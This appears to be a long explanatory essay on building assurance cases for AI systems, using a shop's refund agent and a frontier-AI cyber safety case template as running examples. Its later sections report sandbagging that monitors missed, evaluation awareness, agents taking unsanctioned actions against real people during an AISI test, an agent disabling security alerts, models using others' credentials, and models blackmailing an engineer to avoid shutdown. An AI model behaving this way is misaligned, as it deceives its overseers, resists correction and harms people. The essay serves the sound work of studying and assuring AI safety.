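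Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. It is attractive because a guard only has to check the circumstances that actually arise, whereas a conventional verifier would have to show that the agent behaves properly in all circumstances.

The conclusion also needs the premise that the fourth step does not apply to the guard itself. Someone must be able to specify exactly what the guard should check and build it without learned components. This is possible for the refund cap and the block on disputed orders, but doubtful for many other guards.

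The argument also applies only where the first step applies. Bloomfield and Rushby use "strong" assurance for failure rates of around one in a billion, "modest" for one in a million and "weak" for one in a thousand, and they accept that testing may be enough for everyday risks. A double refund is an everyday risk, so the shop's case can rely more on tests of the agent than an aircraft maker's case could rely on tests.

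The fourth step might weaken as researchers learn to interpret neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but they consider it well short of what assurance needs. In their 2024 paper, they also argue that language models have no explicit model of the world and should therefore be expected to fail often. The case for guards does not depend on that more doubtful claim, because an agent that understood the world very well would be just as hard to vouch for if nobody could inspect it.

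The alternative is what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, which gives the AI component credit for careful training, fine-tuning, built-in safeguards and automated examination. AMLAS is closer to this perspective, since it builds a case from the model's data, training and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that work of this kind often fails to assess realistically how bad the harm could be and how much confidence is needed. They still see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them.

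In the double-payment calculation, the 10% figure credits the agent with catching nine out of ten disputes that the software misses. Without this credit, every unrecognised dispute counts as a double payment, and the first term rises from 5 to 50 in 100,000. The software would have to recognise 99.5% of disputes to bring the term back to 5. A shop with good evidence for the 10% figure should use it, but the evidence is hard to collect because 100,000 real requests contain only about 50 disputes that the software misses.

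In their short position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the alignment of opaque AI systems an intractable problem and want engineers to stop pursuing "Safe AI" and instead build systems that use AI safely. This goes too far as a general rule because, as their longer report explains, the guards in many systems cannot work without AI either.

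### Guards that need AI to perceive the world

An unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace is easy to guard. A conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft reaches the boundary, and a conventional guidance system then takes over. A self-driving car's guard has to locate pedestrians, and the programs that do this use machine learning. If the guard checks the car's plans against the car's own data about what is on the road, neither the plans nor the check will account for a pedestrian missing from that data.

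A system must also do more than detect that something is there. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else or unknown, so it never established where she was heading. The second subclaim of the exception pattern was false, although the sensors had detected her in time.

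Bloomfield and Rushby give several answers. Sometimes the operator can change the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. The guard may also work with a cruder picture of the world, as a radar-based emergency brake does. They admit that crude guards don't prevent every kind of accident. One study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, of which forward collisions are only a part, and tests found current emergency brakes ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. An emergency brake may also activate unnecessarily, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

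The main proposal is to add a layer, as nuclear power stations do. One system controls the plant, a second pushes it back if it drifts towards its limits, and a third shuts it down. The safety claim rests on the third. In a car, the main system might mistake an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle system, also built with AI, could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. The safety case needs evidence only that the middle system makes emergency stops rarer, not that it is safe, and that evidence can be fairly weak.

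This is a clever way to use components that nobody can fully show to be reliable. In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues did not know whether layered protection was practicable for machine learning, and the 2025 report treats assurance for AI-based perception as a research topic. Where no crude guard covers a hazard, the extra layer has no dependable backup. Splitting the road into micro-domains helps only if the selector picks the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough for conventional software or for AI supported by credible evidence. But if the selector applies the city-traffic guard on a motorway, it produces an unrecognised exception, so its errors add to the term that already dominated the refund calculation.

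The shop has both kinds of guard. A notice of dispute is like the edge of the airspace, because ordinary software can read it. A photograph of a broken kettle is more like the pedestrian, because a program that judges whether the damage is real will itself use machine learning. The shop, too, could change the task, by requiring customers to return anything worth more than £30, whatever the photograph shows.

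### Failures that the guard shares with the AI

If the main system and its guard each fail once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100 million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, as does the pedestrian detector's majority vote over five camera frames. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask in their templates for evidence of independence, or at least a limit on how far the failures depend on each other.

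Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can produce this evidence when the required failure rates are very low. They also see no strong reason to believe that systems fail independently, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In one San Francisco accident, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a driverless Cruise taxi that dragged them several yards. Two perception systems from different companies might both fail in that situation, since probably neither company's tests included it.

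The same mistake is easy to make with the refund agent. The 10% in the calculation has to be measured on disputes that the software missed. Suppose the shop measured it on all disputes instead, and found that the agent fails to notice one in ten. Those failures might include all of the 5% that the software misses, because both rely on the order record, and a late notice is missing from it. The total would then be about 51 in 100,000, not 6.

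Measures such as giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer make shared failures less likely. To deal with the remaining doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby avoid multiplying probabilities. In their layered design, the difference between the two AI systems only has to support the modest claim that emergencies become rarer, and the conventional guard at the end supports the strong claim by itself. This is sound as long as such a guard exists. If every layer needs AI, they consider the arrangement weakly assured at best.

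### Systems with no stated requirement

A guard recognises a failure by comparing what the system does with what it should do. For agents that handle correspondence, research or programming, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify or check, and that people tend to know it only when they see it. The hazards are also unclear, because they depend on where and how people use the system. Some harm involves no malfunction, as when an agent competently helps someone make a biological weapon.

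E must be something that a guard can check without repeating the agent's work. Defining E as "the agent's answer is wrong" makes the split logically valid but almost useless, because recognising E is then generally as hard as knowing the right answer. For a few tasks, though, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, if an AI system writes a program together with an explanation of why it is correct, conventional software may be able to verify the result, or return a counterexample and make the system try again.

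Where this is impossible, their best suggestion is to build a system for a specific purpose and write the case about that system. An adviser on medicines may run on a general-purpose language model, but it doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, and the software around the model can block them. Once the purpose is fixed, developers can work out the hazards, and the guard has something to check. The refund agent already benefits from this. The approach does little to solve the problem of general-purpose systems, but it is a reason not to deploy one where a narrow system would do.

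For agents that have to stay general, the remaining options are weaker. Guards can check for broad properties, such as whether an output breaks the law. Repeating a request with a different race or gender can expose bias. A second AI system can review the first, but the two may share blind spots, particularly if they learned from much the same text. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating this would require good evidence about the behaviour of a learned component, and the dependability perspective starts from the view that such evidence is unavailable at high levels of confidence.

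Bloomfield and Rushby also emphasise resilience more as systems become more general. Resilience means accepting that some failures will happen and preparing to recover from them. A shop can do this because it can apologise, pay compensation and survive a bad month. For irreversible harm, they would use resilience techniques only to give early warning and detect near misses, so that people can step in before the system reaches a critical stage.

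## Splitting a claim by hazard when the list of hazards is incomplete

Engineers design guards and recovery plans against particular hazards, so somebody first has to list the hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an impostor who asks the refund agent for another customer's money. The risk from it combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In a hazard split, the author claims separately for each listed hazard that its risk is acceptable, and concludes that the risk from the whole system is acceptable. If R(h) means "the risk from hazard h is acceptable", the step is

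s₁ AND s₂ AND R(h₁) AND … AND R(hₙ) IMPLIES c

The sideclaim s₁ is that the list contains every important hazard, and s₂ is that risks which are acceptable singly are also acceptable together.

When the risks have numbers, s₂ is a matter of arithmetic. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) sketches a case that counts a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. Five hazards, each just below this limit, could together total nearly five times the limit. Giving each hazard a share of the limit prevents this, as with the firm's £10,000.

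Because s₁ covers only "important" hazards, the shop can ignore meteorites, but a hundred minor hazards may add up to a serious one. So s₁ has to mean that all the hazards missing from the list together add little to the total risk. Arithmetic can't establish this, because it is a claim about hazards the author has not thought of.

Experience in aviation suggests that arguments go wrong when the list of hazards is incomplete. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, investigators trace accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and no such accident has come from a failure to verify that the system meets its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with. The list also keeps changing during design. A fire-suppression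 system in the electronics bay removes one hazard but adds another, because the suppression system may fail.

### Where the list comes from

Fault tree analysis starts from an accident the analyst has already identified, so it can help the analyst find new causes of that accident but not new accidents. For "the customer gets the money back twice", the tree would join "the software misses the dispute" and "the agent approves the refund" with an AND gate, with the causes of each below it. To draw these branches, the analyst has to know how the parts interact.

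In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects forwards through the system, so each part needs a manageable list of failures. This works for the order database, which can be offline, be out of date, or return the wrong record. But the entry for the language model would have to be something like "writes the wrong thing", which is so broad that it covers both a misspelt name and a disclosed address.

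System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. The analyst names the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each process, and examines each control action in turn. An action may be hazardous if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For "issue a refund", the analyst quickly finds that an entitled customer might never get a refund, an impostor might get one, or a refund might go out before the bank's notice arrives.

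STPA suits the refund agent best because the analyst doesn't need to know what happens inside the model, but the analyst must still know what the control actions are and when each is dangerous. One of the agent's actions is "send a message", and trying to list when a message is dangerous brings back the problem of an incomplete list of hazards. An agent that can type commands into a computer has the same problem, because its single control action, "run a command", covers nearly everything a computer can do.

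The makers of general-purpose models are in a worse position than the shop. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* leaves the early steps of the analysis to whoever builds an application on the model, because hazards depend on use. This works for a shop with a chat window but not for deliberate misuse, since nobody who builds a tool for breaking into computers will write an assurance case for it. The model's developer has to analyse that hazard if anyone does.

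### Arguing from inability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI), set out how a developer could do this for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In their template, the developer argues that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards, which is called an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) lists inability as the first of four types of argument. The other three, for increasingly powerful systems, are control (the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around it), trustworthiness (it could cause serious harm but behaves well) and deference (credible AI advisers assert that it is safe). The shop's £200 cap supports a control argument, because without the payment software nothing would stop the agent from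 approving £5,000.

Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it is the simplest type and because developers in 2024 were mostly relying on it already, often without writing it down. An inability argument works only if every route to the harm requires the missing ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises part of an example case about a company called RobotCorp for not establishing this. That part relied on the claim that a model without stealth and awareness of its own situation could not cause harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Nobody had proved that every such route to harm needs both abilities. The complete case made up for this by examining the routes separately and adding controls.

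An argument from inability also holds only for a limited time. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements have used up this margin, the developer has to write a new case.

### The template node by node

Goemans and colleagues write the template in CAE and number the claims by level. An x in the number marks a sideclaim.

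| Level | Step | Main sideclaim and its support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk domains | Total risk splits into cyber risk (C1.1), weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and others | C1.X: the domains are complete and their total is acceptable. Outside assessments, standard hazard analysis |
| 2. Kinds of attack | Cyber risk splits into conventional attacks (C2.1) and novel attacks (C2.2) | C2.x: together these are all the attacks. Assumed, as a matter of logic |
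| 3. Risk models | Conventional attacks split into scenarios (C3.1, C3.2 and so on) | C3.x: the developer chose the right scenarios. Outside experts |
| 4–5. Proxy tasks | A scenario becomes scores on two sets of test tasks (C4.1, C4.2) | C4.x: the tasks and the pass marks are adequate. Experiments, expert opinion |
| 6. Evaluation settings | Each score becomes several scores, one for each way of running the test | C6.x: these ways are enough. Expert opinion |
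| 7–8. Results | A claim about ability becomes a claim about a test result (C7.1) | C7.x: the testers brought out the model's full ability. Claims C8.1 and C8.2 |

The argument splits the claim by hazard at the top. A risk model is a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target. In C3.1, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should test at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to be a concern in the others.

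From level 4 downwards, the template mostly replaces claims about the world with claims about tests. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which require hacking skills to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. There are two sets, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Testers can run the model by itself, run it with a person giving hints, or give it to people and measure how much better they do. Using only the last setting would miss attackers who build an automated agent on the model, because the agent might do better than the attackers could by chatting with the model.

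A low score shows inability only if other explanations for it are ruled out. C8.1 rules out poor prompts, missing tools and insufficient fine-tuning, and C8.2 rules out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

Sideclaim C1.X contains both conditions on a hazard split. Goemans and colleagues express the limit on total risk in words, because nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit. A reviewer therefore cannot add up several findings of "no unacceptable risk" and check whether the total is too large. Sideclaim C3.x has a known gap, since governments keep some methods of attack secret. Level 5 of the template relies on the assumption, made without evidence, that only the choice of tasks and the pass marks matter. Level 8 relies on the assumption that C8.1 and C8.2 cover every important reason for a misleadingly low score. Goemans and colleagues describe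 uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for this kind of safety case.

### The claim about novel attacks

Level 2 avoids the problem of an incomplete list by having only two entries. Goemans and colleagues treat C2.x as logically true because conventional and novel attacks are opposites, but their definitions don't quite make them so. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel attack uses speculative AI capabilities for "currently unknown methods of attack". An attack that researchers have described in print but nobody has yet tried fits neither definition. This is easily fixed by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, which makes C2.x true by definition. C2.2 then becomes the remainder branch, covering whatever the named branches leave out.

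Nobody can list the scenarios under C2.2, so the template does not analyse cases there. It has three items of evidence instead:

- E2.1: The developer monitors the model, the products built on it and the wider cyber threat.
- E2.2: The developer has a protocol for revising the safety case when monitoring finds something new.
- E2.3: The developer has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

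In the diagram, claim C2.2 is that the system "poses no risk" of a novel cyberattack, while the accompanying text has the more cautious "unacceptable risk". The evidence hardly bears on "no risk". Similarly, a smoke alarm and a fire drill are good reason to think that people will get out of a burning building, but not that the building won't catch fire.

C2.2 is also the claim that Feakins and colleagues criticise for resting on evidence alone. The missing argument would presumably be that the developer will notice any novel attack that uses the model, and will withdraw the model before the harm becomes unacceptable. That step needs at least four sideclaims:

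- Somebody will recognise the attack and trace it to this model.
- The harm will build up slowly enough for the developer to react.
- Withdrawing the model will stop the harm.
- Managers will withdraw it even if this costs them a great deal of money.

Goemans and colleagues recognise most of these problems. The defeaters they list include that harm may outpace monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down, and they leave the answers to a fuller case. They also note that nobody can effectively take an open model offline once people have copied it. They say less about tracing an attack to its source, which may be hard because a stolen password works the same way whoever or whatever stole it.

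If all four sideclaims hold and the harm builds up steadily, the argument gives a limit:

harm ≤ harm per day × (days to detect + days to revise the case + days to withdraw)

Barrett and colleagues put confidence figures on detection, revision and removal, and allowed seven days for the whole sequence. An attack that costs its victims £1 million a day would then cost at most £7 million. But the seven-day limit would do almost nothing to reduce the harm from an attack that wipes the computers of fifty hospitals in its first hour.

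So the evidence supports only "risk found in time", and only for attacks that are slow, visible and reversible enough. C2.2 would be a better claim if it specified an amount of harm and a number of days, because a reader could then dispute them. The branch is in effect an exception split, where the exception is a new kind of attack. The bank notifies the shop when the shop's exception occurs, but an AI developer has to work out from scattered reports that anything has happened.

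### What the strongest models can do now

When Goemans and colleagues wrote the template, no language model release had led to novel attacks, and they considered existing models very unlikely to be able to sandbag. Two years later, the inability argument no longer holds for the strongest models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

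Then, on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any login, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

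Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test's conditions in detail. Some matter more than others for an inability claim.

| Condition | Does it weaken the case against inability? |
|---|---|
| AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off | No, because an inability claim has to be true without safeguards |
| The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack | Yes, for targets with a good security team |
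| A set-up error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Yes, for attackers who are still outside the network |
| One group of Windows protections was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Somewhat |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Hard to tell, because old systems and careless users also help attackers |

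Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Such reservations would carry more weight if AISI had to prove that the models are dangerous, but in a safety case the developer has to show that they are not.

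The first claim in the template to fail is C3.1, which no developer could support given AISI's result. AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, and its test used a fictional company rather than a power station. But the work cost $168 and took 15 hours, well within the non-expert's budget of $1,000 and several weeks, and it looks far beyond an apprentice's ability.

 No developer could support C3.1 with that result on record.

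C4.1 and C4.2 are also doubtful, since they require the model to score low on finding and exploiting weaknesses. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, though the model solved none in the top "Elite" class. Irregular did not calibrate these figures against apprentices, but a model that lacked the ability would have scored lower.

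The same figures cast doubt on testing the easiest scenarios first. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the challenges people had graded as harder were no harder for the model. The reasoning behind C3.x also helps only if a model fails the easiest scenario. The developer may then be able to skip the rest, but if the model passes, the developer has to examine all of them.

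As a result, C2.1 and C1.1 lose their support, although they may still be true. OpenAI instead based its release of GPT-6 Astra on training, monitoring and restrictions, which belong to control and trustworthiness arguments. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

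The claims about misleadingly low scores, C8.1 and C8.2, matter only when a model scores low. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the company's monitors did not detect it. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this unprompted, and the template relies mainly on fine-tuning, rather than monitoring, to expose sandbagging. Still, a developer can no longer dismiss C8.2 by arguing that models lack the skill to sandbag undetected.

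Developers also cannot count on predicting the next jump in capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

An earlier incident exposed a hazard that the template's cyber branch does not cover. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access but, CyberScoop reports, had not anticipated how extensive or severe the agents' actions would be. Every risk model in the template involves a human attacker whom the AI system helps, but this incident had no such attacker. An author might put the incident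 under loss of control, a separate domain at level 1, but the template covers deployment and the incident happened during a test.

### Filling the remainder

Any list of hazards can be given a remainder like C2.2 by adding an entry, h₀, for "any hazard not listed above". This moves all the doubt about s₁ into R(h₀). That branch may be nearly empty for a flight controller with a complete specification, but for a learned system it contains the behaviour the assurance case was supposed to deal with, which is whatever the model does that nobody specified.

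Evidence for R(h₀) has to hold whatever hazards the branch turns out to contain. Monitoring meets this condition only in part. The developer need not know the hazard in advance, but somebody has to recognise it in time to act. Monitoring also depends on being able to withdraw the system, so E2.3 is worthless for a model that anyone can copy. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's to become available during 2027.

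Limits on access reduce the number of people who can cause harm. OpenAI, for example, makes its model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. This requires no list of attacks, but it assumes that the danger comes from users and that the developer can identify the dangerous ones. It would not have prevented the July incident, in which the users were government safety testers.

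Limits on consequences depend least on knowing the hazard. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so whatever the models invented could damage only simulated machines, as long as the isolation held. Isolation is less certain when the models under test are good at breaking into networks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments, like inability arguments, will eventually fail because both need the system's abilities to stay below some threshold. How soon this happens depends on the control. A more capable model is better at persuading a human reviewer, but the £200 cap holds until the agent can break into the payment software.

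The shop's daily stop on refunds is a limit of this kind and covers part of the shop's remainder. Suppose ordinary refunds come to £2,000 a day and the shop sets the stop at £3,000. A sudden fault of any kind, including one that nobody has imagined, then costs at most £3,000 before a person looks. A slow fault that loses £400 a day never triggers the stop and costs £12,000 in a 30-day month, which is over the firm's limit, so the shop also needs someone to check a sample of refunds. Misleading answers do not pass through the payment software, so the shop has no total to cap and will mostly learn of an unforeseen kind of bad answer when a customer complains.

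## From test results to claims about behaviour in use

Before the launch, no customer has had a chance to complain, and the shop has only its test report. According to the report, the agent decided all 2,000 simulated refund requests correctly. The firm's losses, though, will depend on real requests. An author gets from one to the other by substitution, and most assurance cases for AI systems have such a step near the bottom, as the cyber template does where it puts hacking exercises in place of attackers. With T for the claim about the test, U for the claim about use and s for the sideclaim, the step is

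s AND T IMPLIES U

The sideclaim s, that the test represents use, covers two inferences. The first is from the 2,000 requests to all the requests the testers could have written in the same way, and it can be justified statistically. The second is from the testers' requests to the customers' requests, and it depends on facts about customers that can't be derived from a formula.

Authors often don't explain why their test results support their claims about behaviour in use. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases based on AI evaluations rest on many assumptions about the scope and limits of testing, and that developers should state and justify them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that models often do well on published tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the companies usually don't explain why the results nevertheless indicate safety.

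### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the agent decides a fraction p of requests wrongly, and each test is an independent draw from the same requests. The probability of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 clean tests support the claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

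The shop's 2,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 1.5 in 1,000 on the error rate. If customers make 3,000 requests a month, that is at most four or five wrong refunds on average, or about £900 at £200 each. The earlier estimate of £6,000 allowed an error rate of 1%, for which 300 clean tests would have been enough. The shop has plenty of tests, provided they are independent and match real use, and somebody notices every failure.

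The last condition is easy to overlook when a language model grades the answers. Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's advice about safety tests, gives the example of an AI judge that passes a harmful response because the response includes a warning. If the grader catches only a fraction g of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(gn). If it misses half, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a bound of only 1 in 500.

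### Independence

Testers rarely write 2,000 requests from scratch. Suppose the shop's testers wrote 40 basic stories, such as a parcel that never arrived, and had a language model produce 50 versions of each with different names, products and spelling mistakes. If the agent handles all 50 versions of a story the same way, the 2,000 tests contain only 40 independent results. The bound is then about 7%, which would allow wrong refunds of more than £40,000 a month.

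The right number is probably between 40 and 2,000, because a change of wording sometimes changes a language model's answer. The shop could make a rough estimate from earlier versions of the agent that failed some tests. If the failures were concentrated in a few stories, the number of stories matters more than the number of requests.

Test results also stop being independent evidence once the shop uses them to repair the agent. Suppose the agent fails 30 tests, the shop rewrites the prompt until the agent passes them, and the final report shows 2,000 successes. The shop chose the prompt because it passed those tests, so they are no longer a random sample of what the agent will face. The shop needs to test the agent on new requests that nobody consulted while changing the prompt.

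### The match with real use

Even 2,000 independent tests may leave out something customers do. Suppose one real request in ten comes with a photograph, but none of the test requests did. If the agent decides 20% of requests with photographs wrongly and makes no errors on the kinds of request tested, it decides 2% of all requests wrongly. That could cost the firm £12,000 a month, even though the test report is accurate.

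Dishonest customers make the test requests less representative of requests in use, because they try different stories until one works and then repeat it. A story that is rare in the tests may therefore be common in use.

To test on real requests, the shop could have the agent propose a decision on each one for a month while staff make the actual decisions. The mix of requests would then match real use, but customers would be talking to staff, who ask different questions from the agent, so the conversations would still differ. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a more elaborate version, in which the company takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has a new model continue from the same point. If the new model uses a tool in a way that the original model did not, a separate language model makes up the tool's response based on the recorded ones. The tasks are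 realistic, but an inconsistent made-up response can reveal to the model that the situation is artificial.

OpenAI also monitors models as they do real work inside the company. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A tester would probably not have thought of that misunderstanding. But the company's observations depend on the work its researchers give the models and on what its monitors catch. Its safeguards may also stop an action before anyone learns how it would have ended.

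Its third method is to give auditor agents a lot of computing power and let them alter tasks until a model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. This kind of search can find failures that random requests would almost never reach. However, the 3/n rule does not apply to it, because the attempts are not independent and are not sampled the way requests arise in use. Therefore 3,000 attempts that find no failure give no particular bound on the failure rate. Their value as evidence depends on how good the auditor is at finding failures that exist.

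### What the score measures

A test can use realistic requests and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and states that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Many tests count refusals instead. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that a model that refused every question about suicide would do well on such a test without directing anyone to help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

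The refund agent also needs both measures, so the 2,000 requests must include enough valid ones to support a separate bound on wrongful refusals. With 1,800 fraudulent requests and 200 valid ones, all decided correctly, the bound on wrongful refusals is 1.5%, ten times the bound for the whole set.

Anthropic's other main complaint is about single-prompt tests. People can extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may still handle the fifth badly. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to each answer, and the tested model fails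 if any of its responses is inappropriate.

If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 1% of ten-reply conversations will contain a wrong reply. So 3,000 clean replies do not support a bound of 1 in 1,000 for conversations. Escalation raises the risk per conversation further, because it makes later replies riskier than early ones.

### Training on cases like the test

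When a model fails a test, developers train it to do better, but the improvement may not carry over to situations outside the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's older models had behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They averaged the results of three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

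Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas, all showing an assistant that resisted the temptation, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the tests taught the model to pass them but did not reduce its misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They see the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its developers had trained it on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weak evidence at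 best, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Another set of training examples worked better. In these, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself has no tools and no temptation to misbehave. This training achieved the same improvement on the test dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's audit. So good behaviour on a test can carry over to other settings, depending partly on how the developer trained the model. A low score for blackmail is better evidence about behaviour in use if the training contained nothing like the blackmail test, so an assurance case that quotes the score should also describe the training. However, the audits are also tests, so these results show only that improvement can carry over from one artificial setting to another, not that it carries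 over to real use.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters for an assurance case if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the results are then unreliable evidence of its behaviour in use, even if the tasks are identical.

An agent may be able to recognise a test from simple clues. If the shop's simulated customers all have order numbers ending in 000, or ask for refunds on parcels that will be sent next year, the agent may treat the conversation as an exercise. It might then apply the refund policy with unusual care, or be more generous than usual because no real money seems to be at stake. The shop cannot tell from the score alone which has happened.

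Evidence from the AI companies also indicates that tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in use. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being in a test, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that awareness of the test had made it look slightly better than it was. At OpenAI, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to check) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in use. If this holds more widely, a test may support the claim "this model is safer than the last one" but not "this model ignores fewer than 1 in 1,000 warnings", because no standard correction can be applied when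 the direction of the error varies.

Making test environments harder to distinguish from real use helps support the sideclaim. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real deployment data. This is direct evidence for part of the sideclaim, and few assurance cases offer any. It doesn't cover the rest, because a realistic scenario may still seldom occur in use, and the study lists the coverage of its scenarios among its limitations. OpenAI also warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise an environment that seemed realistic to the previous one.

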